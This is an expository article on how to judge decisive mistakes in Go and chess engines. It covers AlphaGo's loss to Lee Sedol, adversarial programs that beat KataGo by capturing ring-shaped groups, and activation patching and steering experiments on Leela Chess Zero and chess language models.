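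With these values of σ, and a value of 1 to represent a late endgame, the model gives the following losses in winning chances.

| Change in lead | σ = 13 (professionals, start of game) | σ = 5 (KataGo, start of game) | σ = 1 (late endgame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From +1 to −1 | 6 points | 16 points | 68 points |
| From +40 to +30 | 1 point | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Losing two points can therefore decide a level endgame, while losing ten from a lead of 40 makes almost no difference. The near-certain defeats in Chen and colleagues' positions also look less extreme. Chen and colleagues included an atari in Z if it was at least 4 points worse than the best move. For professionals at the start of a game, a 4-point loss from a level position would lower the chance of winning by only about 12 percentage points.

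Programs that choose moves by winning chances often give away points when they are far ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say this starts at a winning chance of about 98 per cent. Judged only by points, these moves would count as mistakes, although they hardly affect the result. Gao excludes such late moves when measuring how well professionals play, starting from the point where the leader's winning chance stays above 90 per cent, or the lead stays above 3 points, for the rest of the game. This rule works only for finished games, because it depends on the leader never falling back below the threshold.

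Winning chances can also be misleading when a large lead slowly disappears. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a game in which Black starts with a large handicap and loses points steadily. Black's winning chance stays above 90 per cent for a long time, then collapses when Black falls behind. The last small mistake was just one of many, although it appears to have lost the game. A graph of the score shows the steady decline.

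A large loss sometimes lasts only one move. Gao looks for pairs of consecutive moves, one by each player, that lose nearly equal amounts, each more than 5 points or 10 percentage points of winning chances. This can happen when both players overlook the same large move. The first player loses points by leaving it for the opponent, who gives them back by also playing elsewhere. The engine shows two serious mistakes, but the expected result is about the same as before them.

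The estimated margin is an average, and it can favour the player who is more likely to lose. If Black has a 70 per cent chance of losing by 2 points and a 30 per cent chance of capturing a large group and winning by 20, Black's average margin is +4.6. For the same reason, a player who is behind may do better with a move that loses points on average. Suppose White will certainly lose by 2 points after a safe move, while an invasion wins by 10 one time in five and otherwise loses by 12. The invasion lowers White's average margin from −2 to −7.6 but raises the chance of winning from 0 to 20 per cent.

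## Decisive Go moves that the program's evaluation missed

Most figures for how much a Go move loses come from a program's estimates, which can stay high for several moves after the program makes a losing mistake. This happened to AlphaGo in 2016 and, much more severely, to versions of KataGo from 2022 onwards.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, and won the first three. Lee played White in the fourth game. He took territory along the edges and in the corners, let AlphaGo build influence at the top and in the centre, and then invaded there. AlphaGo handled the invasion well, and by move 77 commentators had begun to regard Lee's position as lost.

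Lee's move 78 was a wedge at L11, between black stones on K11 and M11. AlphaGo replied at K10. White's group in the centre eventually broke out, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180. American Go E-Journal (2016) reports that commentators thought move 78 was brilliant and AlphaGo's reply a mistake.

AlphaGo's *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said its estimate was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87 (WGBH, 2016). AlphaGo made three moves in between. Someone looking for the mistake on a graph of these estimates would probably blame move 85, the last move AlphaGo made before the drop, although professional commentary described its play from 83 to 85 as appropriate.

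After the estimate fell, AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves, up to move 101. Programs that choose moves by simulated winning chances often do this when they are behind, because they favour moves that win only if the opponent misses a simple answer. The late drop in AlphaGo's estimate may therefore have led it to damage its position further. The professional An Younggil considered move 105 the final losing move. If that is right, move 79 lost much of AlphaGo's advantage but did not decide the game.

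According to Hassabis, as cited in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, AlphaGo had given move 78 less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A search guided by such probabilities spends almost no time on the move, as with the queen sacrifice in the chess example. The low estimate explains why AlphaGo hadn't prepared for the wedge, but not why it answered badly once the wedge had been played. DeepMind's Aja Huang later said the network that suggests moves had not guided the search to the right continuation.

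### Whether move 78 worked

Black's best answer was probably L10, which puts the wedge stone in atari from below. Redmond, a professional, said on the day of the game that move 78 enabled Lee to win. The American Go E-Journal reported the next day that he had reviewed the game and was convinced the move did not work. Another professional, Kim Myungwan, reached the same conclusion about L10, luigi reported in the forum thread *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zer* (2018).

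In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, written on the day of the game, apetresc (2016) asked whether White could get anything better than a ko after L10. White would probably lose that ko because Black had many threats nearby. During the game, some professionals suggested that the wedge could have worked if White had played G11 first.

Computer analysis of move 78 gave mixed results. Leela Zero is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. In the 2018 thread, Uberdude quotes an amateur who had it play both sides after move 78. Its first replies as Black matched AlphaGo's, so it also missed L10. A poster in a parallel discussion, *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, nevertheless concludes that move 78 was not enough to win. This is weak evidence, because a program that misses Black's best reply may also miss White's best follow-up.

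*AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the service's KataGo engine keeps a comfortable lead for Black. Huang also said in June 2016 that a corrected AlphaGo kept its advantage after move 78.

If Black was already winning and replying at L10 keeps the win, move 78 did not change the result under perfect play. It could still have been Lee's best choice against an opponent likely to miss L10. Similarly, a chess move that allows scholar's mate can be right against an opponent who rarely notices the mate.

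### Groups that form a ring

AlphaGo's estimate was wrong for eight moves in one game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a type of position that KataGo consistently misjudges. They trained a second program to beat KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of 1,000 games, even with KataGo searching enough to be much stronger than any human. The second program plays at novice level and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by capturing a *cyclic group*, a large group of connected stones that forms a closed loop.

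The smallest ring has eight stones, on C3, D3, E3, C4, E4, C5, D5 and E5, with D4 in the middle. On an otherwise empty board, it has 13 liberties, 12 outside and one inside. Without the stone on C3, the other seven still form one connected group with 12 liberties, because D3 and C4 are linked through the other five stones. Closing the ring adds one liberty but no special protection.

In the games, the rings are much larger and have enemy stones inside. A person can judge a ring like any other group. It is safe if it can connect to a safe group, capture some of the stones around it, or make two *eyes*, which are separate enclosed points that the opponent can't fill at the same time. Otherwise, the opponent can capture the whole ring.

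Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. On move 189, it could still have saved its ring of stones and won by a huge margin. The researchers think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape.

In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swings up and down several times first.

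A Go expert on the team measured how early the decisive mistake came by finding the last move on which KataGo could still have won in each of 50 lost games. That move came an average of 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured in the 25 games with less search, and 8.4 moves before in the 25 games where KataGo searched far more. If KataGo's estimate of its chances falls one move before the capture, it falls roughly five to seven moves after the decisive mistake.

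The delay also varied from game to game, with a standard deviation of nearly three moves in each set, so counting back a fixed number of moves from the swing would often lead to the wrong move.

### Breaking the ring without changing the game

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo misjudged these positions simply because they were complicated. They used pairs of nearly identical positions, and in one position of each pair they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone to a neighbouring point. The changes left the best moves and the safety of every group the same, and altered the score by at most one point.

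Many versions of KataGo's network, saved at different stages of training, evaluated the two positions very differently, although the evaluations should have been almost the same. In Chen and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, moving one stone changed whether a threat was real, so a good evaluation had to change too.

A test like this can expose an error even if nobody knows the exact value of either position. If two positions have the same true value but the estimates differ by d, at least one estimate is wrong by d/2 or more. For example, if the estimates are 95 and 5 per cent, at least one is wrong by 45 percentage points or more.

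Two of the 256 grids of activations in the network's 26th layer also changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. They did not change this way in a control pair where the ring was already open in both positions. This links the two grids to the ring, but Wang and colleagues caution that the misjudgement may originate in an earlier layer.

### What further training achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with cyclic groups to start 0.08 per cent of its training games. The resulting networks soon defended well against Wang and colleagues' original program. But after further training against the new networks, that program won 47 per cent of its games against one of them, still by capturing cyclic groups.

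In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

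The table shows how often each version lost to an opponent trained specifically against it or a closely related version. *Visits* measure how much the program searches before each move.

| Version | Visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before this training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
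| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not a fair ranking of the defences, because the opponents had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search. But with each defence, the program still often lost to an opponent that people find easy to beat.

KataGo learned to handle the rings it trained on, but variations that look almost the same to a person still caused large errors. After the nine rounds of training, it beat all the earlier attackers. However, a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as KataGo, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, that attacker won only 4 per cent, so the training did help when KataGo also searched more.

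The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think a more likely cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves, so they rarely meet an opponent who tests this weakness. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which a network combining the two designs handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional one but was still vulnerable.

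Another opponent beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits without using a ring. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repetition prevented it from recapturing.

### What a swing detector would report

Suppose a program marks a move as decisive whenever KataGo's evaluation changes sharply. The table gives simplified values for KataGo's side in a game it loses this way.

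| Moment | True value under perfect play | KataGo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last chance to save the ring | 1 | 0.99 |
| After KataGo plays elsewhere | 0 | 0.99 |
| Just before the capture | 0 | 0.01 |

The move that lost the game shows no swing. A later move that changed nothing shows a swing of 0.98.

The move gap also fails. Before the last chance, KataGo rates both the saving move and the move elsewhere at about 0.99, so the gap is close to zero and the position looks quiet. A detector that ignores positions once one side's winning chances exceed 90 per cent would skip it.

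These errors are especially likely in the program's own games. KataGo plays elsewhere because it overrates the result, so the bad move and the wrong evaluation have the same cause. When a person makes the mistake, an engine with different weaknesses is more likely to detect it immediately.

### Searching deeper

More search often helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win, and gave it more visits.

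| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Running a 500,000-visit search on every move of a game would be slow, but a detector could run one on a few suspicious positions. Choosing those positions is difficult because the first, shallow search shows nothing unusual.

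Five other positions came from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits. Wang and colleagues report that 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home computers, so a billion would take over four days.

The captures were probably not far away, given the averages of six to eight moves. But the same network guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches. If the network gives the capturing moves low probabilities and rates every other line as a win, most of the extra visits go to lines that seem to confirm the original estimate.

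### Asking a second engine

A second engine can help catch such misses if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, KataGo's analysis of Lee's wedge keeps the lead that AlphaGo lost. Leela Zero would have been a poor check on that move because it chose the same reply as AlphaGo.

Other engines have the same weakness with rings. Wang and colleagues' program won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against another strong program, ELF OpenGo, without training against either. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. People have since used rings to beat both programs and several others.

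Suppose two engines each miss 5 per cent of critical positions. If their misses are independent, 0.25 per cent of critical positions are missed by both. If the second engine misses half of the positions that the first one misses, that rises to 2.5 per cent. Agreement between two engines trained in similar ways is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, although disagreement is a good reason to look more closely.

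Playing the game out many times, as Keren did, can have the same problem. If two copies of KataGo continue from a position with a doomed ring, the attacking copy may also miss the capture. The measured loss from not defending would then be small. That estimate could be correct for games between those two copies but badly wrong for a game against a person who understands the position.

An exact solver or a human expert is more independent, but solvers work only for small or nearly finished positions, and experts can't examine millions of moves.

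### Working backwards from the finished game

Once KataGo's ring has been captured, anyone can see what happened without an engine. An analyst can step back through the game to a position where a different move would have saved the ring. Wang and colleagues' expert found the last chances to save it this way. The method resembles building a tablebase, except that it follows a single game.

At each step, someone still has to judge whether the alternatives would have worked. This is fairly easy for a ring that is about to be captured but hard in a complex middlegame. The expert deliberately chose ten positions with relatively clear right and wrong moves for the search test, so the results may not apply to less clear positions.

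A player's last chance to save the game may also come after the most important mistake. In AlphaGo's fourth game, DeepMind identified move 79 as the mistake, the program's estimate fell at move 87, and An considered move 105 the final losing move. Someone working backwards would reach move 105 first and might stop there, although the error at move 79 probably lost more.

Finally, an analyst who starts from lost games will miss mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. In one set of 50 games, KataGo used a million visits per move and won only nine. In five of those wins, the expert found that KataGo's opponent had at some point had a certain win with best play but let the ring escape. KataGo was therefore in a lost position at some point in at least 46 of the 50 games, and an analyst who examined only its 41 defeats would have missed the other five.

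## Editing the activations of chess networks

Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's blind spot by changing stones on the board and comparing the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers can also edit the activations directly, without changing the board. If the network then chooses a different move, the edit must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

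*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with those it computed for another position. *Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations to push the network's choices towards or away from a quality such as aggression. Researchers mostly use patching to find out what information a network relies on, and steering to change how it plays.

### Patching one square

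In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) patched activations in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which gives each legal move a probability. They used the network without the engine's usual search, but it still plays strongly. A bot that chooses moves directly from a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

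The network keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information among all the squares. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The network then converts the scores into probabilities.

Patching takes three runs of the network:

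1. Run it on the original position and note the probability of the best move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, where that move is bad, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one square in one layer, swap in the 768 saved numbers. Let the remaining layers finish as usual and compare the probability with the one from the first run.

In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The altered board differs from the original only on h6, and, as expected, patching that square has the largest effect in early layers. In late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, because the network's score for the knight move is read from that square. But in the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, even though White doesn't move a piece there until the turn after the sacrifice.

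The same pattern held on average across about 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues count each player's moves separately, so the rook move to h4 is the third move. They measure the effect of a patch in log odds. If the best move has probability p, its log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.88}$, or 0.153, so a move with a probability of 50 per cent (odds of 1) would fall to 0.153/1.153, or about 13 per cent.

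For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square except the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55 in the same layer, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

They also found a single attention value, one of about 1.5 million, that passes information from the third move's target square to the first's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 reduces a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

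A simple classifier could also predict the third move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. This shows that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires editing the activations.

### Puzzles chosen for one best move

The figure of 1.88 comes from a very unusual set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave a probability of at least 50 per cent to every move the player had to find, while a much smaller network gave each of those moves no more than 10 per cent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was close to forced. Only 2.5 per cent of the puzzles met these conditions.

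The researchers selected the altered boards in a similar way. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the boards that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10 per cent but hardly changed the small network's, then used the one that affected the small network's choices least. The patching results therefore come from positions where a subtle difference ruins the best move.

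Every position in the set is critical by design. In an ordinary position with four reasonable moves, Leela may rely much less on a particular future move, and patching one square might have little effect. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Sacrifices are also overrepresented. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17 per cent.

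### Longer lines and two good moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect varied greatly. The effect was largest when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move. It almost disappeared when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to, perhaps because a capture there is easy to choose without looking further ahead. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of what the network can use.

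Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of around one half. Patching the target square of one line's first move consistently made the network more likely to choose the other line. Patching the square of that line's third move often had the same effect.

These puzzles are a useful contrast to the earlier set. An edit that moves 37 points of probability from one line to the other changes the choice of move as much as the patch at h4 might. But if the two lines really are equally good, the switch has almost no effect on the expected result, even if every other move on the board is bad. Cruz doesn't measure the effect on the expected result.

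### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

Steering can also improve a network's moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) read move probabilities from Leela's network after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. In some puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the right move had the highest probability after an earlier layer but not after the last one.

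They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68 per cent. Patching gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, so the network was still representing the winning line. Late layers gave more weight to safe moves than earlier layers, which suggested that a general preference for safety was overriding the solution.

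To test this, Sandmann and colleagues needed a direction for safety. One of their measures was an old Stockfish evaluation term for the opponent's threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the term changes, $\Delta c_m$, and averaged the changes using the network's own probabilities:

$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

This number shows how strongly the network favours moves that reduce threats. They then calculated which small change to the activations would raise it fastest, and averaged the answer over 10,000 positions from general play and all 64 squares. The result is one direction v of length 1. Steering adds it to the activations h at every square of a chosen layer:

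$$h' = h + \alpha\, r\, v$$

Here r is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, and α sets the strength of the edit. A negative α makes the network respond less to the opponent's threats.

The best results came from steering at layer 13, the second to last, with a strength (α) of −0.5. The unedited network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Steering raised this to 92.4 per cent when the researchers chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other. Steering in random directions did substantially worse. With the strength fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved. It also solved 71.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

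The gain on puzzles is convincing, but aggressive play works better in puzzles than in most positions. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, which in an ordinary position usually just loses a piece. The same edit could easily make Leela play worse in the ordinary positions that make up most of a game.

### From probabilities to expected score

The patching studies measure only whether an edit changes the move, not how much the change hurts the player's chances. Steering experiments on puzzles come closer to measuring this, but they count solved puzzles rather than game results.

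Suppose an edit changes the network's probabilities in position s from π to π′, and the unedited network plays the rest of the game. If the network draws its moves from these probabilities, the average cost is

$$\sum_a \bigl[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\bigr]\,Q(s,a)$$

When all the lost probability goes from the normal move $a_0$ to a single replacement $a'$, this is simply the amount of probability that moved, multiplied by the cost of the altered move:

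$$\Delta p \times \bigl[Q(s,a_0) - Q(s,a')\bigr]$$

A fall from 50 to 13 per cent is a shift of 37 points. The table uses invented costs.

| Position | Probability moved | Cost of the replacement | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Quiet | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The edit changes the network's choice equally often in both positions, but it loses 30 times as much in the critical one.

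The effect also depends on which moves gain the probability. If 30 of the 37 percentage points go to a move that is 0.02 worse and the other 7 to one that is 0.60 worse, the average loss in value is about 0.05. The fall in the best move's log odds doesn't distinguish this case from the two in the table.

Log odds can also make a small change in probability look large. In one forgotten puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues set the single attention value found by Jenner and colleagues to zero. The right move's log odds fell by 1.79, nearly as much as in the average patching result, but its probability fell only from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Even if the moves replacing it were worse by 0.60 in expected score, the overall expected score would fall by less than 0.03.

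### When only the top move counts

Chess networks are often set to always play their most probable move. An edit to the activations then has no effect on the game until it makes another move more probable than the normal one. At that point the network switches moves, and its position worsens by the full difference in strength between the two.

Let $p_1$ be the probability of the top move and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. If an edit lowers the top move's log odds by δ and leaves the proportions among the other moves unchanged, the runner-up takes over when

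$$\delta > \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

For a fall of 1.88, the runner-up needs at least 15 per cent of the top move's original probability.

| Top move before | Top move after | Points lost | Runner-up takes over if it began with at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 21 | Impossible |
| 80% | 38% | 42 | 12% |
| 50% | 13% | 37 | 8% |

In the first row, the other moves share only 5 per cent, so none of them can overtake the top move. The edit lowers that move's probability by 21 points without making the play worse. In the last row, a runner-up that began with 30 per cent easily becomes the top move. If it is 0.60 worse, the network loses 0.60 because of the edit, whereas a network that picked moves at random according to its probabilities would lose 0.22 on average.

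An average fall of 1.88 therefore doesn't show how often the move changes. Sandmann and colleagues counted this directly in forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown that look-ahead was active and the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Setting the attention value to zero removed the right move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them.

The rule also suggests that edits will often change moves where the choice matters least. In a quiet position, the two leading moves might have probabilities of 30 and 28 per cent, and a fall of 0.07 is enough to swap them. In a critical position that the network handles well, they might have 90 and 4 per cent, and the same swap takes a fall of 3.1. A count of changed moves could therefore include hundreds that barely affect the results.

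Forgotten puzzles are an exception, because they are critical positions in which the network is unsure or wrong. The network assigned the right move a median probability of 16 per cent in forgotten puzzles and 80 per cent in solved ones. This difference may be one reason steering gained many more puzzles than it lost.

### What search can correct

In its usual form, Leela doesn't play straight from the policy network. It runs a tree search like AlphaZero's, which chooses moves much as UCT does but multiplies the exploration bonus by the policy network's probability, P(s, a):

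$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

As in UCT, Q is the search's running average and N counts visits. If an edit cuts P from 0.50 to 0.13, the move gets about a quarter of its former bonus, and the search may take longer to try it. But the replacement's bonus shrinks with every visit, and if its results are poor, the search tries other moves.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. When they had the engine use the probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead of the last, the top move changed in 23.3 per cent of the puzzles that the normal network solves. They also gave the normal engine the forgotten puzzles, and the table shows how often it played the first move of the solution.

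| Search limit (positions) | Solved puzzles, earlier layer's policy | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 53.7% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 78.3% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.99% | 99.1% |

The average loss from an edit therefore has to account for the chance that the change remains after the search. Suppose each wrong move in the middle column loses 0.60. Using the earlier layer then loses an average of 0.14 per puzzle without search, and less than 0.01 with a search limited to eight positions.

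This works because only the policy came from an earlier layer in these tests, which left the engine's evaluations intact. Leela's policy and its estimate of the result share the same 15 layers, so an edit inside those layers can change both. If the edit is active in every position the search examines, the search may confirm the bad move instead of correcting it, much as extra visits confirmed KataGo's mistakes with doomed rings.

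### A skill direction in whole games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, played thousands of complete games with steered networks. These were small language models trained on 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They learned to predict the next character without being given the rules of chess.

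Estimating how good the players are helps such a model predict their moves. Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones. The difference is a direction for skill. Karvonen added it to the activations in several layers at every character of the game to make the model play better, or subtracted it to make the model play worse.

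The opponent was Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Each setting covered 5,000 games, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves. Karvonen calls the results win rates, but a draw counts as half a win, so they are average scores.

| Model and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
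| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, adding skill raised the larger model's score by only 2.7 points, while subtracting it lowered the score by nearly 58. With 5,000 games per setting, the margin of error for a difference between two scores is about 2 points, so the gain is probably real. But Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate small improvements.

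The gain is much larger after random moves, plausibly because a game that begins with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. A classifier that estimates skill from the model's activations labelled 99.4 per cent of such games as low skill. Adding the direction may partly cancel the model's low estimate of the players' skill, letting it use more of the ability it already had.

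Random moves probably produce more positions with one urgent move, but they also change the model's estimate of the players. The scores don't separate these effects, so the two kinds of start can't be used to compare quiet and critical positions.

Edits to a language model can also produce illegal moves. In another experiment, Karvonen erased a piece from the model's internal representation of the board, without changing the text of the game, to make the model move as if the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from about 41 to 92 per cent, but it lowered the share that were legal on the real board from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent.

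Karvonen kept the skill edits weak enough that more than 98 per cent of moves stayed legal. Even at 98 per cent, more than half of 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt if the attempts were independent. How a test handles these attempts can therefore affect the score.

### Adding up repeated edits

A steered model is under the influence of the edit at every turn, so its loss over a game combines the effects of many altered moves. Let V and Q be the expected scores if the *unedited* player takes over against the same opponent. Suppose the edited player reaches positions $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ on its turns and plays moves $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ there. Then

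$$V(s_1) - \text{average result} = \text{average of } \sum_t \bigl[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

This follows from the definitions. After each move and the opponent's reply, the average of V in the next position equals Q for the move just played. These terms cancel over the game, leaving only the value at the start and the result at the end. If the unedited player always makes the same move in a given position, each term in the sum is the value lost by altering one move.

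The sum runs over the positions that the edited player actually reaches. Suppose the unedited player would win a certain game, which contains two critical positions. In each, the edit leads to a losing move 37 per cent of the time. Adding the two costs gives 0.74. But in 37 per cent of games the first mistake has already lost, and a second one costs nothing. The true loss is

$$0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.37 \approx 0.60$$

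The edit can also change how many critical positions arise. A player steered towards aggression may reach five in a game instead of two. If each one independently carries a 10 per cent risk of losing a won game, the total risk rises from 19 to 41 per cent. An estimate of the edit's harm based on positions from the unedited player's games would leave out this increase.

Small losses add up too. With the costs in the earlier table, 30 quiet positions can lose as much as one critical position.

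Two tournaments by Sandmann and colleagues suggest how quickly occasional bad moves add up, although neither involved steering. In the first, Leela's full network always played its most probable move and was rated 2268, close to a reference version of the network at 2292. In the second, the full network chose its moves at random according to the probabilities it gave them, while the reference version still played its top move. The reference version's score against all its opponents rounded to 100 per cent, so the full network scored at most 8 per cent against it, even if it took all the points hidden by the rounding.

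One of their solved puzzles suggests why. The network gives the winning knight sacrifice a probability of 87.6 per cent and spreads the rest over 37 other moves, none above 1.4 per cent. Sampling a move from these probabilities picks one of the other 37 about one time in eight. If most positions were like this, a 40-move game would contain about five nearly random moves.

Removing a layer shows that puzzles can be a misleading guide to whole games. The policy from the second-to-last layer chooses the right first move in 43.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles, where the full network's choice is always wrong. But that policy is rated 1670, nearly 600 points below the full network, and would expect to score about 3 per cent against it. This doesn't show that steering against safety is harmful, because steering is a much gentler change than removing a layer, and the tournaments compared different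 layers without testing steered networks against unsteered ones.

### The comparison nobody reports

None of the four papers reports the direct test, which is to make the same single edit in matched critical and quiet positions and then play the games to the end. Karvonen measured game results but edited the activations at every move, and the Leela studies edited single positions without playing them out.

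Keren's results on timing suggest that the difference could be large. A fair test would pair positions from the same stage of the game with similar evaluations but different move gaps. From each position, the researchers would apply the edit for one move, then remove it and let the unedited network continue against a fixed opponent. They would also play games without the edit, and games with a random direction of the same length, to check that the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network.

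Two programs that always play their top moves will repeat the same game, so researchers would have to sample some of the later moves from the networks' probabilities. The number of games needed depends on the position. With a typical number of draws, 125 games with the edit and 125 without give a margin of error of about 0.10 in the average score, enough to detect a drop of 0.60. Measuring a drop of 0.02 to within 0.01 takes about 12,500 games of each kind, though researchers could spread these over many quiet positions.

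The results should show separately how often the edit changed the move and the average loss per changed move. If the network is confident in the critical positions, the edit may change only 2 per cent of its moves there. At a loss of 0.60 per changed move, the average loss over all the critical positions would be 0.012. In the quiet positions, the edit might change 60 per cent of moves at a loss of 0.02 each, which also averages 0.012. The two averages would be the same, although the loss per changed move is 30 times as large in the critical positions.
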